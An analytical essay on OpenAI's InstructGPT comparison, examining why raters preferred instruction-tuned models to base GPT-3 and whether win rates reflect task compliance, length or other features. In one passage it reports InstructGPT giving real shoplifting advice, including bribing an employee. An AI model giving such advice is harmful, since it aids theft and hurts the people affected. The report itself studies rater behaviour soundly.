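# Why human raters preferred instruction-tuned models to base models, and what their ratings rewarded

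## Base models, tuned models and how raters compare them

A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next in a given text. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a huge body of existing text by adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. A model with only this training is a base model. Developers usually then train it further to follow instructions, using answers that people wrote, people's judgements of the model's outputs, or both. The result is a tuned model. ChatGPT and the assistants that followed it run on tuned models.

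OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) contains the best-known comparison of base and tuned models. Raters, people whom a company pays to score or rank outputs, preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion. Such a preference is hard to interpret because raters can prefer one output to another for several reasons at once.

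### What a base model does with an instruction

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) illustrate the difference between base and tuned models with an example. They gave the same one-line prompt in French to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and to InstructGPT, OpenAI's name for its tuned versions of GPT-3. The prompt asked for a short story, in French, about a frog who travels through time to ancient Greece.

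GPT-3 wrote three more requests for stories, none of which included a frog. The first was about a child who wants to know everything about the games of the gods and ends up inside one of their tales, the second about a young man's adventure in a distant age, and the third about a schoolchild whose imaginary friend lets him travel in time. InstructGPT wrote a story in which a lost and exhausted frog jumps into a time machine, wanders through an ancient city by way of the Roman forum, and keeps jumping through the centuries until she gets to Greece.

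GPT-3 was doing what it had been trained to do, which was to predict text from the internet. A line that asks for a story on a set subject plausibly comes from a page of writing exercises, where the next line is another exercise. Fortune (2022) gave an English equivalent, in which GPT-3 is asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and might well produce a request to explain climate change to a six-year-old, then one about the big bang. Ouyang and colleagues also asked GPT-3 what the list named C was for in a piece of code, and it produced four multiple-choice options and no answer, as if it were continuing an exam paper.

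These examples illustrate the failure but provide very little evidence of how common it is. Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompts to show this behavior, though they did not select among the outputs. They also note that GPT-3 answered the question about the code roughly half the time.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists four ways base models mishandle a question: they repeat it, invent further questions, add background to it, or answer it in a way that people don't like, for instance incoherently. In the last case, the model has at least attempted the task. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, gives an example of this last fault. Lambert gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly supplied George W. Bush, then continued with Jeb Bush, John McCain,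 an internet gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped. Both outputs contain the right answer, so anyone who prefers the second is rewarding something other than knowledge of who was president.

A base model already has many of the abilities of its tuned version. OpenAI described its tuning as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 had but that were hard to bring out through prompt wording, and the tuning took less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training. Lin and colleagues had a tuned Llama 2 model answer 1,000 requests, then checked which tokens the base version would have favored at each position. On average, the tuned model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The differences were mostly in words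 of style and caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". These figures somewhat overstate the base model's ability, because at each position it was given the tuned model's answer up to that point, and continuing an answer is much easier for a base model than starting one.

Putting a few worked examples (a request, a good answer, another request, another good answer) before the real request helps a base model answer it, because an answer is then the most plausible continuation. GPT-3 with such a prefix is called "prompted GPT-3", and it is a stronger baseline for a tuned model than GPT-3 alone. Researchers still need this method. For example, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives base models three question-and-answer pairs before most test questions, because these models don't reliably follow a bare instruction.

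The term "base model" has also come to cover more kinds of model since 2022. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a stage that many developers now add before tuning, in which the model still learns by predicting the next token, but from text that includes question-and-answer pairs and instructions with responses. The survey reports that even 1% of instruction data at this stage noticeably reduces the tuning needed later. Recent base models may also have been trained on a good deal of text written by other language models. According to *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), OpenAI's davinci-002 was the last model in its comparison trained without such text. The gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT is therefore probably wider than the gap between a current base model and its tuned version, so a rating study on newer models isn't quite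 a repeat of the original one.

### How developers tune a model

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good answers to example prompts, and developers train the base model to predict those answers one token at a time. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and assembled about 13,000 training prompts with answers. The model learns from these examples what an answer looks like, but the training data includes no bad answers marked as bad.

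A reward model supplies that missing judgement. It takes a prompt and an output and returns a score that predicts how much raters would like the output. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine outputs to the same prompt, broke each ranking into pairs (nine outputs make 36), and fitted the reward model to those pairs. If the first output in a pair scores d points higher than the second, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. The score doesn't show why raters would prefer an output. If they tended to like longer outputs, the reward model will score longer outputs higher, whether or not anyone intended it.

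In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score when the language model drifts too far from its starting point, because the reward model is unreliable on text unlike the text that people judged. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early application of RLHF to text, also used the penalty for another purpose. In its experiments on continuing a passage in a set style, raters judged only the style, so the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. InstructGPT had both kinds of tuning, first SFT and then RLHF.

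To choose each token, a program divides the model's raw token scores by a number called the sampling temperature, converts the results to probabilities, and draws at random from them. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, a lower one makes the most likely tokens even more likely, and one close to 0 almost always produces the most likely token. For the French example, Ouyang and colleagues sampled InstructGPT at 1 and GPT-3 at 0.7 because GPT-3 performs badly at high temperatures. They say this put InstructGPT at a slight disadvantage.

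### Scores, rankings and win rates

OpenAI's raters first rated the quality of each output separately, from 1 (worst) to 7 (best), and gave it yes-or-no labels for particular faults, such as failing to follow the instruction or giving harmful advice. Then they saw all the outputs for the same prompt together and ranked them from best to worst. The interface encouraged ties between outputs that seemed about equally good.

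The raters worked from written instructions to look for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless. The instructions explained each word at some length and included a test for borderline cases, in which raters imagined asking a customer assistant for help with the task and picked the output they would rather get back. Because the raters hadn't written the prompts, they had to guess what the customer wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that the guess could differ from the customer's real intention.

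A quality score shows how much better one output is than another, but only if the rater uses the scale consistently. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that people had trouble making fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number. Comparing outputs side by side was easier and turned out to be almost as useful for training, but it is still noisy. When researchers on that project independently picked the best of four outputs on two of their tasks, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks.

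Rankings can be used to calculate the win rate, the figure that most studies report. It is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one model's output to another's, with a tie counted as half. Ouyang and colleagues mostly compared models with their largest SFT model, which performed near the middle of the models they tested, but they also compared some models directly with each other.

A win rate measures how often one model's output is better than another's, but not by how much, so a high win rate can come from differences so slight that a reader would hardly notice them. Suppose two models answer the same ten prompts. On eight of them, model A's output deserves a 5 and model B's a 4, while on the other two A's deserves a 1 and B's a 7. Model A has a win rate of 80%, but its average quality score is 4.2 and B's is 4.6. If A had earned a 7 on each of those eight prompts and B a 1,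 A would be a much better model, but its win rate would still be 80%.

### What a preference could be for

If raters do prefer tuned models, often and by a wide margin, they could be rewarding at least five things. The first is task compliance, or whether an output attempts what the prompt asks and keeps to its stated limits. The second is coherence, or whether the text avoids contradictions, wandering and needless repetition. The third is truthfulness and safety, which the written instructions give top priority for most tasks. The fourth is surface features, such as length, a confident tone or agreement with the user, which can sway a reader regardless of the content's quality. The fifth is conventionality, or how closely an output resembles the most expected response to its prompt.

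An invented example shows how these can differ. The prompt is "Explain to a child, in one sentence, why leaves turn yellow in autumn." One output reads: "A leaf is yellow all summer under its green, the way a table is brown under its cloth, and in autumn the cloth comes off." The other reads: "Leaves turn yellow in autumn because the weather gets colder! When the chilly air arrives, it paints each leaf a beautiful golden colour. Isn't nature amazing? Next time you go for a walk, see how many golden leaves you can find!"

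The tablecloth answer keeps to one sentence and is true, since the green pigment breaks down and uncovers yellow that was already there. The chilly-air answer takes four sentences and gets the explanation wrong, but it is more cheerful and much closer to what most people would expect to read. Both are coherent, so coherence favours neither. A rater who cares about the instruction or the facts should pick the tablecloth answer, and one who responds to length, warmth or familiarity should pick the chilly-air answer. But a rater who picks the tablecloth answer could be rewarding either obedience or accuracy, and only another pair, in which the obedient answer is the false one, could separate the two.

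Real comparisons between base and tuned models are usually worse for this purpose than the invented one. In the frog example, InstructGPT's story does the task and GPT-3's list of further exercises does not, but the story is also more than twice as long and stays with one character throughout, so it comes out ahead on three of the candidates at once. Truthfulness hardly applies to a time-travelling frog. Conventionality is hard to judge because a time machine is about the most predictable way to get a frog to ancient Greece, but the list was also predictable in its own way, since it came from a model trained purely to predict text.

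## The InstructGPT comparison

The frog story and GPT-3's list of exercises were responses to a single prompt. For their main results, Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to judge outputs from GPT-3 and several tuned versions of it on a test set of 3,196 prompts, most of them short.

### Raters, prompts and models

According to Scale AI (2022), a company that supplies data labellers, OpenAI hired some of its raters directly as freelancers and the rest through Scale AI. All 40 or so first had to do well on a screening test. Candidates flagged text that might upset people, ranked outputs from best to worst, wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI's researchers did the same flagging and ranking and looked for candidates who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. They also graded the written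 answers and looked for a score of 6 out of 7. Neither cut-off was strict, and the final choice was subjective. The researchers wanted people good at spotting harmful text, but a test like this also favours people who already like the same outputs as the researchers.

Nineteen of the raters answered an anonymous survey. About three-quarters were under 35 and almost nine in ten had a bachelor's or master's degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), followed by American (17%).

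The test prompts came from customers of OpenAI's API, which lets outside developers send prompts to its models. The customers had typed them into the Playground, a web page for trying out the models, while using an early version of InstructGPT trained only with SFT. The researchers removed prompts that began with the same long passage, kept at most 200 from each customer, and split the rest so that no customer had prompts in both the training data and the test set. This kept the models from doing well just because they had seen near copies of the test prompts.

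Raters also sorted the prompts by task. Ouyang and colleagues give the breakdown for the reward model's training prompts, which came largely from the same source as the test prompts. Generation, or requests to write something new, made up 45.6%. Open questions made up 12.4%, brainstorming 11.2%, chat 8.4%, rewriting 6.6% and summarising 4.2%, and the remainder was mostly classification and work on a supplied text. The customers' prompts are private, but the researchers wrote similar ones, such as a request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, makes friends with a seal and returns home, and a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career. Well over half the prompts were like these, with no single right answer for a rater to check an output against.

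The researchers started from GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. At each size they tested GPT-3 alone, prompted GPT-3, a model with SFT only, and models with both SFT and RLHF. RLHF had made the models worse at several standard tests, so in one variant, called InstructGPT, the researchers mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into the RLHF stage. This recovered much of the lost performance and hardly changed the raters' preferences.

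Prompted GPT-3 needed a prefix, which the researchers chose fairly casually. Two of them, Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida, each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3 and came up with their two best prefixes. They used one of Almeida's, which got GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model. Much less effort went into the prefix than into tuning, which drew on tens of thousands of prompts and months of raters' work, and a more thorough search might have found a prefix that helped GPT-3 more.

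### How the small model beat the large one

Ouyang and colleagues' best-known result is that raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3, but they print no percentage for it. Instead, they plot how often raters preferred each model's outputs to those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, and the small InstructGPT scores higher than the large GPT-3. They say the result also holds for prompted GPT-3.

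Comparing two models by their win rates against a common baseline can give a different result from asking raters to choose between them directly. Suppose a rater ranks one output each from the small InstructGPT, GPT-3 and the SFT model on ten prompts. On two prompts the order from best to worst is GPT-3, InstructGPT, SFT. On three it is InstructGPT, SFT, GPT-3, and on the other five it is SFT, GPT-3, InstructGPT. InstructGPT's win rate against the SFT model is then 50% and GPT-3's is 20%, yet the rater prefers GPT-3's output to InstructGPT's on seven of the ten prompts.

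Real ratings are unlikely to follow this pattern, and two findings support the headline result. First, the raters' 1-to-7 quality scores don't depend on any baseline, and Ouyang and colleagues report that these scores largely track the preferences. Second, the researchers did compare the largest models directly. Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons (95% confidence interval ±3 points) and to prompted GPT-3 in 71% (±4 points), so a good prefix made up some of GPT-3's deficit but not most of it.

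### Preference without capability

The small model's win is more surprising because tuning had not made it as capable as the large one. Ouyang and colleagues also ran their models on standard tests that a program can mark. The scores below are for models given no worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3, 1.3B | InstructGPT, 1.3B | GPT-3, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (share correct) | 0.549 | 0.552 | 0.781 |
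| DROP (0 to 100) | 17.68 | 14.71 | 27.53 |
| SQuADv2 (0 to 100) | 51.97 | 45.46 | 64.30 |
| French to English (BLEU, 0 to 100) | 30.65 | 25.77 | 38.92 |
| News summaries (ROUGE-L, 0 to 1) | 0.182 | 0.214 | 0.196 |

In HellaSwag, a model is given the start of a short description, such as a scene of people water-skiing, and must pick the only one of four possible next sentences that makes sense. Random guessing would score 0.25. The small InstructGPT scored 0.552, almost exactly the same as the small GPT-3 before tuning and far below the large GPT-3. DROP's questions about a passage require some counting or comparing, such as finding the second-largest age group in a town's census figures. The small InstructGPT scored about half as high as the large GPT-3 on this test. It also scored below the large GPT-3 on SQuADv2 (questions about a passage, some of them unanswerable), on translation, and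 on all four other language tests in the same table.

The small InstructGPT beat the large GPT-3 only on summarising, and that result needs some caution. The figures for summaries of news articles are identical to those for Reddit posts for all twelve models, so at least one of the rows is probably a copying error.

These tests aren't a perfect measure of capability either. DROP is scored by how much the output's words overlap with the correct answer's, so a model loses points for writing a full sentence where the answer key has two words. This mattered a lot for the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which scored 15.23 on DROP to GPT-3's 27.53. When the prompt included a few worked examples showing what an answer should look like, most of the gap disappeared, with InstructGPT scoring 33.34 to GPT-3's 35.27. With the same help, the small InstructGPT still scored 23.89 to the large GPT-3's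 35.27, so its gap isn't mainly a matter of format. Format also can't explain the HellaSwag results, because the model writes nothing on that test and the researchers check which ending it gives the highest probability.

So tuning left the small model about as capable as before, yet raters preferred the tuned version to a model more than 100 times its size. A model could therefore have the qualities raters rewarded without being good at reading comprehension, translation or common-sense inference. This fits the mix of prompts, since writing a story about a bear and a seal takes far less ability than answering DROP's questions. Ouyang and colleagues accordingly limit their conclusion that tuning is more cost-effective than making a model bigger to the kinds of task their customers submitted.

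### Models tuned on academic tasks

Ouyang and colleagues also compared InstructGPT with two versions of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, one tuned on about a million examples from FLAN and the other on about a million from T0. FLAN and T0 are large collections of academic language tasks, such as classifying a review or answering a question about a passage, with an instruction attached to each task. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model in 78% of comparisons and to the T0 model in 79%, each plus or minus 4 points. On the 1-to-7 quality scale, the FLAN and T0 models did better than GPT-3 alone and about as well as GPT-3 with the prompt Almeida had found in an hour.

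Ouyang and colleagues offer two explanations. First, academic collections are full of classification and question answering, which are easy to mark automatically, but these tasks made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, they think academic collections lack the variety of real users' requests. Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison doesn't test either. InstructGPT also had RLHF from the same group of raters, and the FLAN and T0 models didn't. The SFT model is a fairer match, since it had no RLHF and learned from about 13,000 prompts. It still beat both. The FLAN model's win rate against it was 29.8% and the T0 model's was 26.8%, a much wider gap than the word "slightly" in the paper's introduction suggests.

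These figures also show how well win rates against a common baseline predict a direct comparison. InstructGPT's win rate against the SFT model was 73.4%, and the FLAN model's was 29.8%. By the formula that reward models use to turn a lead in points into a chance of winning, InstructGPT is about one point above the SFT model and the FLAN model is about 0.86 points below it. InstructGPT should therefore lead the FLAN model by about 1.87 points and win 87% of direct comparisons, but it won 78%. For T0, the same calculation predicts 88%, and the actual figure was 79%. The predicted order was right both times, but the predicted win rates were about nine percentage points too high. The headline result depends only on the order, so this error doesn't undermine it, although the small InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 may be narrower than the chart suggests.

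### Doubts about the design

The test prompts put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. They came from people using an early InstructGPT, who had good reason to write instructions because instructions worked. GPT-3 customers had learned to write the beginning of a text and let the model continue it. The researchers wrote examples resembling these prompts, including "Baby name ideas for a boy: 1. Alfred 2. Theo 3." and the opening of a story in which someone startles a character named Casey. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison on real prompts from GPT-3 customers and found no significant change in the results, though the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse than before. OpenAI reported the same in its announcement. This is probably the most useful check in the paper, because it shows that raters still preferred the tuned models on prompts suited to a base model.

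The raters who judged InstructGPT had also written example answers and ranked outputs for its training, so they might have preferred it because it reflected their own taste. To check this, the researchers hired a second group from the same two suppliers, who took no screening test and produced none of the training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The researchers also split the original raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and used them to predict the choices of the fifth. The predictions were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters whose choices the models had trained on. InstructGPT's appeal evidently wasn't limited to the people who had trained it. But the new raters were doing the same paid job for the same company, so their preferences are weaker evidence of what people with other standards would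 prefer.

Most comparisons had only one rater because of cost. When several raters judged the same outputs, the original raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time and the new ones 77.3%. Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call their rates quite high and note that researchers on an earlier OpenAI project, who judged only summaries, agreed 73% of the time.

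Random disagreement between raters can't explain the 85% win rate, because it pushes win rates towards 50%. It may even have hidden part of InstructGPT's lead. Suppose that every pair contains one better output and that every rater picks it with the same probability. Agreement of 73% then implies a probability of about 84%, so a model that was better on every prompt would win only about 84% of its comparisons, no more than InstructGPT did. This calculation is crude and probably exaggerates the noise, because most of the pairs that raters compared during the project came from tuned models, and a tuned output must be easier to tell from a GPT-3 output than from another tuned one. But it does suggest that 85% is close to the highest win rate possible with these raters. A bias that all the raters shared, such as a liking for long answers, would raise agreement and couldn't be detected from these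 figures.

The raters also had to guess what the customers wanted. They didn't know where a prompt came from or what the customer meant to do with the output, and they marked 7.9% of the test prompts as unclear in intent. The customers were also an unusual group, because OpenAI admitted people from a waiting list for most of the project, and the first names on it came from its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues write that they tuned the model to the preferences of a particular set of raters, researchers and customers, and that they don't claim these were the right people to ask. They didn't collect ratings from the customers, so they couldn't check the raters' judgments against the customers' own.

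The tuned models had one further advantage, which the paper doesn't discuss. The researchers trained InstructGPT with several settings and kept the versions that people rated highest for quality. They chose the SFT, FLAN and T0 models, and the prefix for prompted GPT-3, by their scores from the reward model, which predicts the same people's preferences. Only GPT-3 without the prefix was not selected for its appeal to raters. The effect is probably small compared with the 85% result against GPT-3 alone, but it makes the 71% result against prompted GPT-3 the fairer of the two.

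Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the comparison. In the checklist for the conference version of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues say they haven't released the code or data needed to reproduce the main results. They also say they give only excerpts from the raters' instructions, because the full text is very long, and don't report what the raters earned.

### What OpenAI told its raters to reward

The published excerpts show what the raters were looking for. OpenAI defined a helpful output as one that follows the user's intention and helps with the task. In its examples, a helpful output uses clear language, answers the question the user meant to ask even if the wording was off, and doesn't assume that "football" means American football. It asks for clarification when an instruction is too confusing. It doesn't ramble, repeat the question or invent circumstances. A polite reply to an email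 shouldn't claim that the sender is free next weekend if nobody said so.

A truthful output contains accurate information and doesn't mislead. A summary must stick to the text it summarises, and if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the output should correct the premise. A harmless output treats people with respect, contains no sexual or violent material that the user didn't ask for, and gives no bad real-world advice.

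These aims conflict, so OpenAI told the raters to rank the more truthful and harmless output higher in most cases, even if another was more helpful. They could rank an output higher if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, as long as it wasn't about a high-stakes matter such as medicine, law or a loan application.

One of the paper's sample prompts shows how the rule might work. It gives a recipe for stuffed zucchini and asks for a shopping list. GPT-3 continued the recipe, writing that the dish should bake at 350 degrees for 20 to 25 minutes. InstructGPT also began with the baking time, but then wrote a shopping list that included eight zucchini and a pound of beef. The recipe gives no amount for either, so InstructGPT made the quantities up, which counts against it as untruthful, while GPT-3 only predicted a sensible next step. By OpenAI's rule, InstructGPT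 should still win, because a list with some invented amounts is much more useful than no list, and the wrong amounts would do no harm.

When the raters were producing training data, OpenAI had them put helpfulness to the user above truth and harmlessness. It reversed that order only for the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues print a prompt that asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 responded with four more questions, including how to get away with murder, while InstructGPT gave actual advice, including bribing an employee. A rater who put helpfulness first would choose InstructGPT's answer, but under the final instructions GPT-3's useless list is arguably better. If the reversal had any effect, it should have counted against InstructGPT on prompts like this one. But only about 7% of the reward model's training prompts involved sensitive content of any kind,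 so the reversal can't have changed the overall win rate much.

The test for borderline cases, which output one would rather get from a customer assistant, makes sense for a company that sells a service, but it favours certain kinds of output. A customer assistant replies to the person who asked, so an output that merely continues the user's text fails, however plausible the continuation. A customer assistant is also polite, clear and careful not to offend, and people don't usually go to one for strange or difficult writing. Yet almost half of the prompts asked for new text, some of it fiction. The published excerpts mention clarity, relevance and brevity, but not originality, humour or surprise. Raters could still reward the last three as helpful, and some may have done so. But in a close call between an odd story and a safe one, the test probably favoured the safe one.

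The instructions matter less for the comparison with GPT-3 than for the training that came before it. If InstructGPT wrote a story and GPT-3 wrote three more writing prompts, almost any instructions would have led the rater to the same choice. During training, the raters were mostly ranking the outputs of tuned models against one another. Many of those outputs must have been about equally good, and in those cases a rater's idea of an assistant could decide which kind of story the reward model learned to score highly. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote their own preferences into the instructions, and they call for more study of how different instructions would change the ratings and the resulting model. They didn't try a second set, so nobody knows how much the 85% and 71% figures would change if raters were told to look for, say, the most interesting output.

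### Comparisons since 2022

These figures all describe GPT-3 and models that OpenAI made from it by 2022. A search found no publication from 2025 or 2026 in which an AI laboratory had people compare a current base model with its tuned version. The 85% is therefore a poor guide to how a rater would choose between a base model and a tuned model today, particularly since base models have changed too.

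The human studies that turned up are small and come from papers with other aims. *BLEUBERI* (2025) compares two ways of tuning Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. One version was trained on scores from a reward model, and the other on BLEU, which counts how many word sequences an output shares with a reference answer. Two people compared the versions' outputs on 120 prompts and judged them about equally good. In the 63 cases where both people had a clear preference, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.34, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each of them chose the two versions equally often, they would have picked the same output about two times in three. Both versions were tuned, so the study can't show how raters would have judged the base model.

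*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) is closer to the subject because it is about using a base model together with its tuned version. Four computer science students scored six outputs per instruction on a scale of 1 to 5. They were asked to consider fluency first, then relevance to the instruction, and then whether the output was "meaningful, insightful, or interesting". These criteria don't include truth, which was near the top of the criteria for OpenAI's raters. The excerpts OpenAI published from its instructions to raters don't mention interest, so the two studies' scores would have measured different things even if they had rated the same outputs.

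## Task compliance

Raters may have preferred the tuned models simply because those models did what the prompt asked and GPT-3 often didn't. Someone who asked for a story about a frog has no use for a list of writing exercises, however well written. If that is the reason, the 85% win rate mostly measures how often GPT-3 missed the task, and it is weak evidence of what people like in an answer.

### Attempting a task and doing it well

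An output can attempt the task and keep to the prompt's limits but still be a bad answer. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. It generated the answer that a pumpkin is a strong magnet, so it would pull the cannonball in and the ball would bounce off. This is nonsense, but it complies because it answers the question. They also asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3 generated a different question, about what one can learn from socks, and an answer to that one. The text is fluent and stays on the subject of socks, but it doesn't attempt the task.

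In its account of a talk by Long Ouyang, the InstructGPT paper's first author, Scale AI likewise writes that GPT-3 produces coherent text but doesn't grasp that it is supposed to accomplish something.

Prompts don't always state their task. OpenAI told its raters that a user who wants a frog story might ask for one, or might just write "There once was a wise frog named Julius" and expect the model to continue. In the second case, the task is to continue the text, so a base model complies by doing what it always does. Raters classified 15.5% of the reward model's training prompts as this continuation style.

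### OpenAI's two ratings of compliance

OpenAI's raters gave each output several yes-or-no labels, including one for whether it failed to follow the correct instruction or task and one for whether it satisfied the constraints in the instruction, such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less." Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on both.

It is hard to tell how much better because the paper shows the rates only as bars in a chart, without values. The chart also pools the 1.3-, 6- and 175-billion-parameter models because there was too little data to show each size separately in the main results. An appendix splits the ratings by size, but also only as a chart. The 85% win rate is for the largest models alone, so it couldn't be properly compared with the pooled rates even if their exact values were known.

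The labels are also imperfect evidence of why raters preferred the instruction-tuned models, because raters filled them in on the same screen where they scored the output's overall quality. A rater who disliked an output for some other reason may have been quicker to mark it as a failure, particularly when the customer's intent was debatable.

InstructGPT didn't always follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues say it performed worse when an instruction had several constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. It also had trouble writing a summary in a set number of sentences.

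### How much of a win rate one fault can explain

Even without the values, we can calculate how large the difference in compliance would have to be to produce the win rates. Suppose each output either attempts the task or doesn't, and raters care about nothing else. If only one output in a pair attempts the task, it always wins. If both do or neither does, the raters split evenly.

Let p be the share of pairs in which only the base model misses the task, and q the share in which only the tuned model does. The tuned model wins all of the first group, none of the second and half of the rest:

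win rate = p + ½(1 − p − q) = ½ + ½(p − q)

The base model's total fault rate is p plus the share of pairs in which both models miss the task. The tuned model's is q plus that same share. The shared part cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so p − q is just the difference between the two fault rates:

win rate = ½ + ½(base fault rate − tuned fault rate)

For example, suppose that out of 100 prompts, the base model fails the task on 40 and the tuned model on 10, including 5 on which both fail. The tuned model wins the 35 pairs in which only the base model failed, loses the 5 in which only it failed, and wins 30 of the other 60. Its total of 65 wins matches the formula, which adds half of the 30-point gap to 50. The result doesn't depend on how often the two models fail on the same prompts.

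Rearranging the formula gives the gap required for a given win rate, which is twice the win rate minus 1. InstructGPT's 85% win rate against GPT-3 requires a gap of 70 percentage points (64 to 76 with the margin of error). Its 71% win rate against prompted GPT-3 requires a gap of 42 points (34 to 50).

For a gap as large as 70 points, GPT-3 would have to miss the task on at least 70% of prompts, even if InstructGPT never missed one. If GPT-3 handled all the continuation-style prompts, and these were as common in the test set as in the reward model's training data, it would have to fail on about 83% of the others. That is possible for a model that answers a request for a story with more requests for stories. But GPT-3 still gave an answer about half the time on the question about the list named C, which the researchers picked to show its failings.

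If GPT-3 failed on half of all prompts and InstructGPT on none, compliance alone would give InstructGPT a 75% win rate. To reach 85%, it would also have to win 70% of the pairs in which both models did the task, for reasons other than compliance.

Explicit constraints can explain much less, because most prompts don't have any. Raters found non-safety constraints in 26.3% of the reward model's training prompts. If the test prompts were similar, GPT-3 broke every constraint, InstructGPT followed every one, and raters otherwise had no preference, InstructGPT's win rate would be about 63%.

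The formula weakens the compliance account most when both models have been tuned. InstructGPT's win rate of 73.4% against the SFT model would require a compliance gap of 47 percentage points, and its 78% against the FLAN model a gap of 56. Developers had trained both the SFT and FLAN models on instructions paired with answers, so it is hard to believe that either one's rate of missing the task was about 50 points higher than InstructGPT's.

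The formula doesn't allow for raters' mistakes, so the real gap would have to be bigger. If raters picked the compliant output only 95% of the time, a win rate of 85% would require a gap of 78 points. The formula also doesn't allow for raters who clearly prefer one failure to another, or who might prefer an output that misses the task to one that does it harmfully, as with the prompt about stealing from a grocery store.

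The biggest omission is that faults tend to occur together, as they did in the frog example. An output that misses the task often rambles or repeats itself too, so even a measured gap of 70 points wouldn't prove that raters were rewarding compliance.

### Getting a base model to do the task

A better test is to get the base model to attempt the task without further training, then measure how much of the tuned model's lead remains. The comparison between InstructGPT and prompted GPT-3 is a rough version of this test. Adding a prefix that took an hour to find to GPT-3's prompts cut InstructGPT's win rate from 85% to 71%. A win rate of 50% would mean no lead, so the prefix removed 14 of InstructGPT's 35 points, or 40% of its lead.

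Compliance may not account for all 14 points. The researchers chose the prefix by the reward model's score, so the prefix could also have given GPT-3's answers a tone or length that raters liked. But prompted GPT-3 probably still missed some tasks, in which case a better prefix would have removed more of the lead.

The prompts from GPT-3's own customers provide a second check. GPT-3 should have missed the task less often on these, so if compliance explained most of its deficit, the deficit should have shrunk noticeably, but the results hardly changed. This weakens the compliance explanation but doesn't rule it out, because some of the sample prompts from this group, such as "Name some rare gems", are bare instructions, and GPT-3 could easily have responded to those with another instruction.

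#### News summaries

Both checks mix many kinds of task. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) covers a single task, so its results are easier to interpret, and its raters had no connection with OpenAI. They scored summaries by ten language models, including three sizes of GPT-3 and three tuned models from OpenAI. The summaries were of 100 articles from a collection of CNN and Daily Mail stories and 100 from a BBC collection. The prompt gave the article and asked for a three-sentence summary, or one sentence for the BBC stories.

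Three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, judged each summary. They marked whether it was faithful to the article and scored its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. The researchers ran the OpenAI models twice, once with only the instruction and once with five example articles and their summaries placed before it. These are the scores for the CNN and Daily Mail stories:

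| Model | Relevance, no examples | Relevance, five examples | Coherence, no examples | Coherence, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350M | 1.84 | 3.85 | 1.92 | 3.73 |
| GPT-3, 6.7B | 1.93 | 4.17 | 1.77 | 3.87 |
| GPT-3, 175B | 3.50 | 4.34 | 2.65 | 3.95 |
| Tuned, 350M | 4.26 | 4.07 | 4.02 | 3.84 |
| Tuned, 6.7B | 4.59 | 4.43 | 4.24 | 4.30 |
| Tuned, 175B | 4.60 | 4.49 | 4.15 | 4.13 |

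With no examples in the prompt, the smallest tuned model beat the largest GPT-3, which had 500 times as many parameters, on both scores. This repeats OpenAI's main result with different raters and a narrower task. The comparison involves some guesswork, because Zhang and colleagues had to infer from the tuned models' names in the API how OpenAI had trained them.

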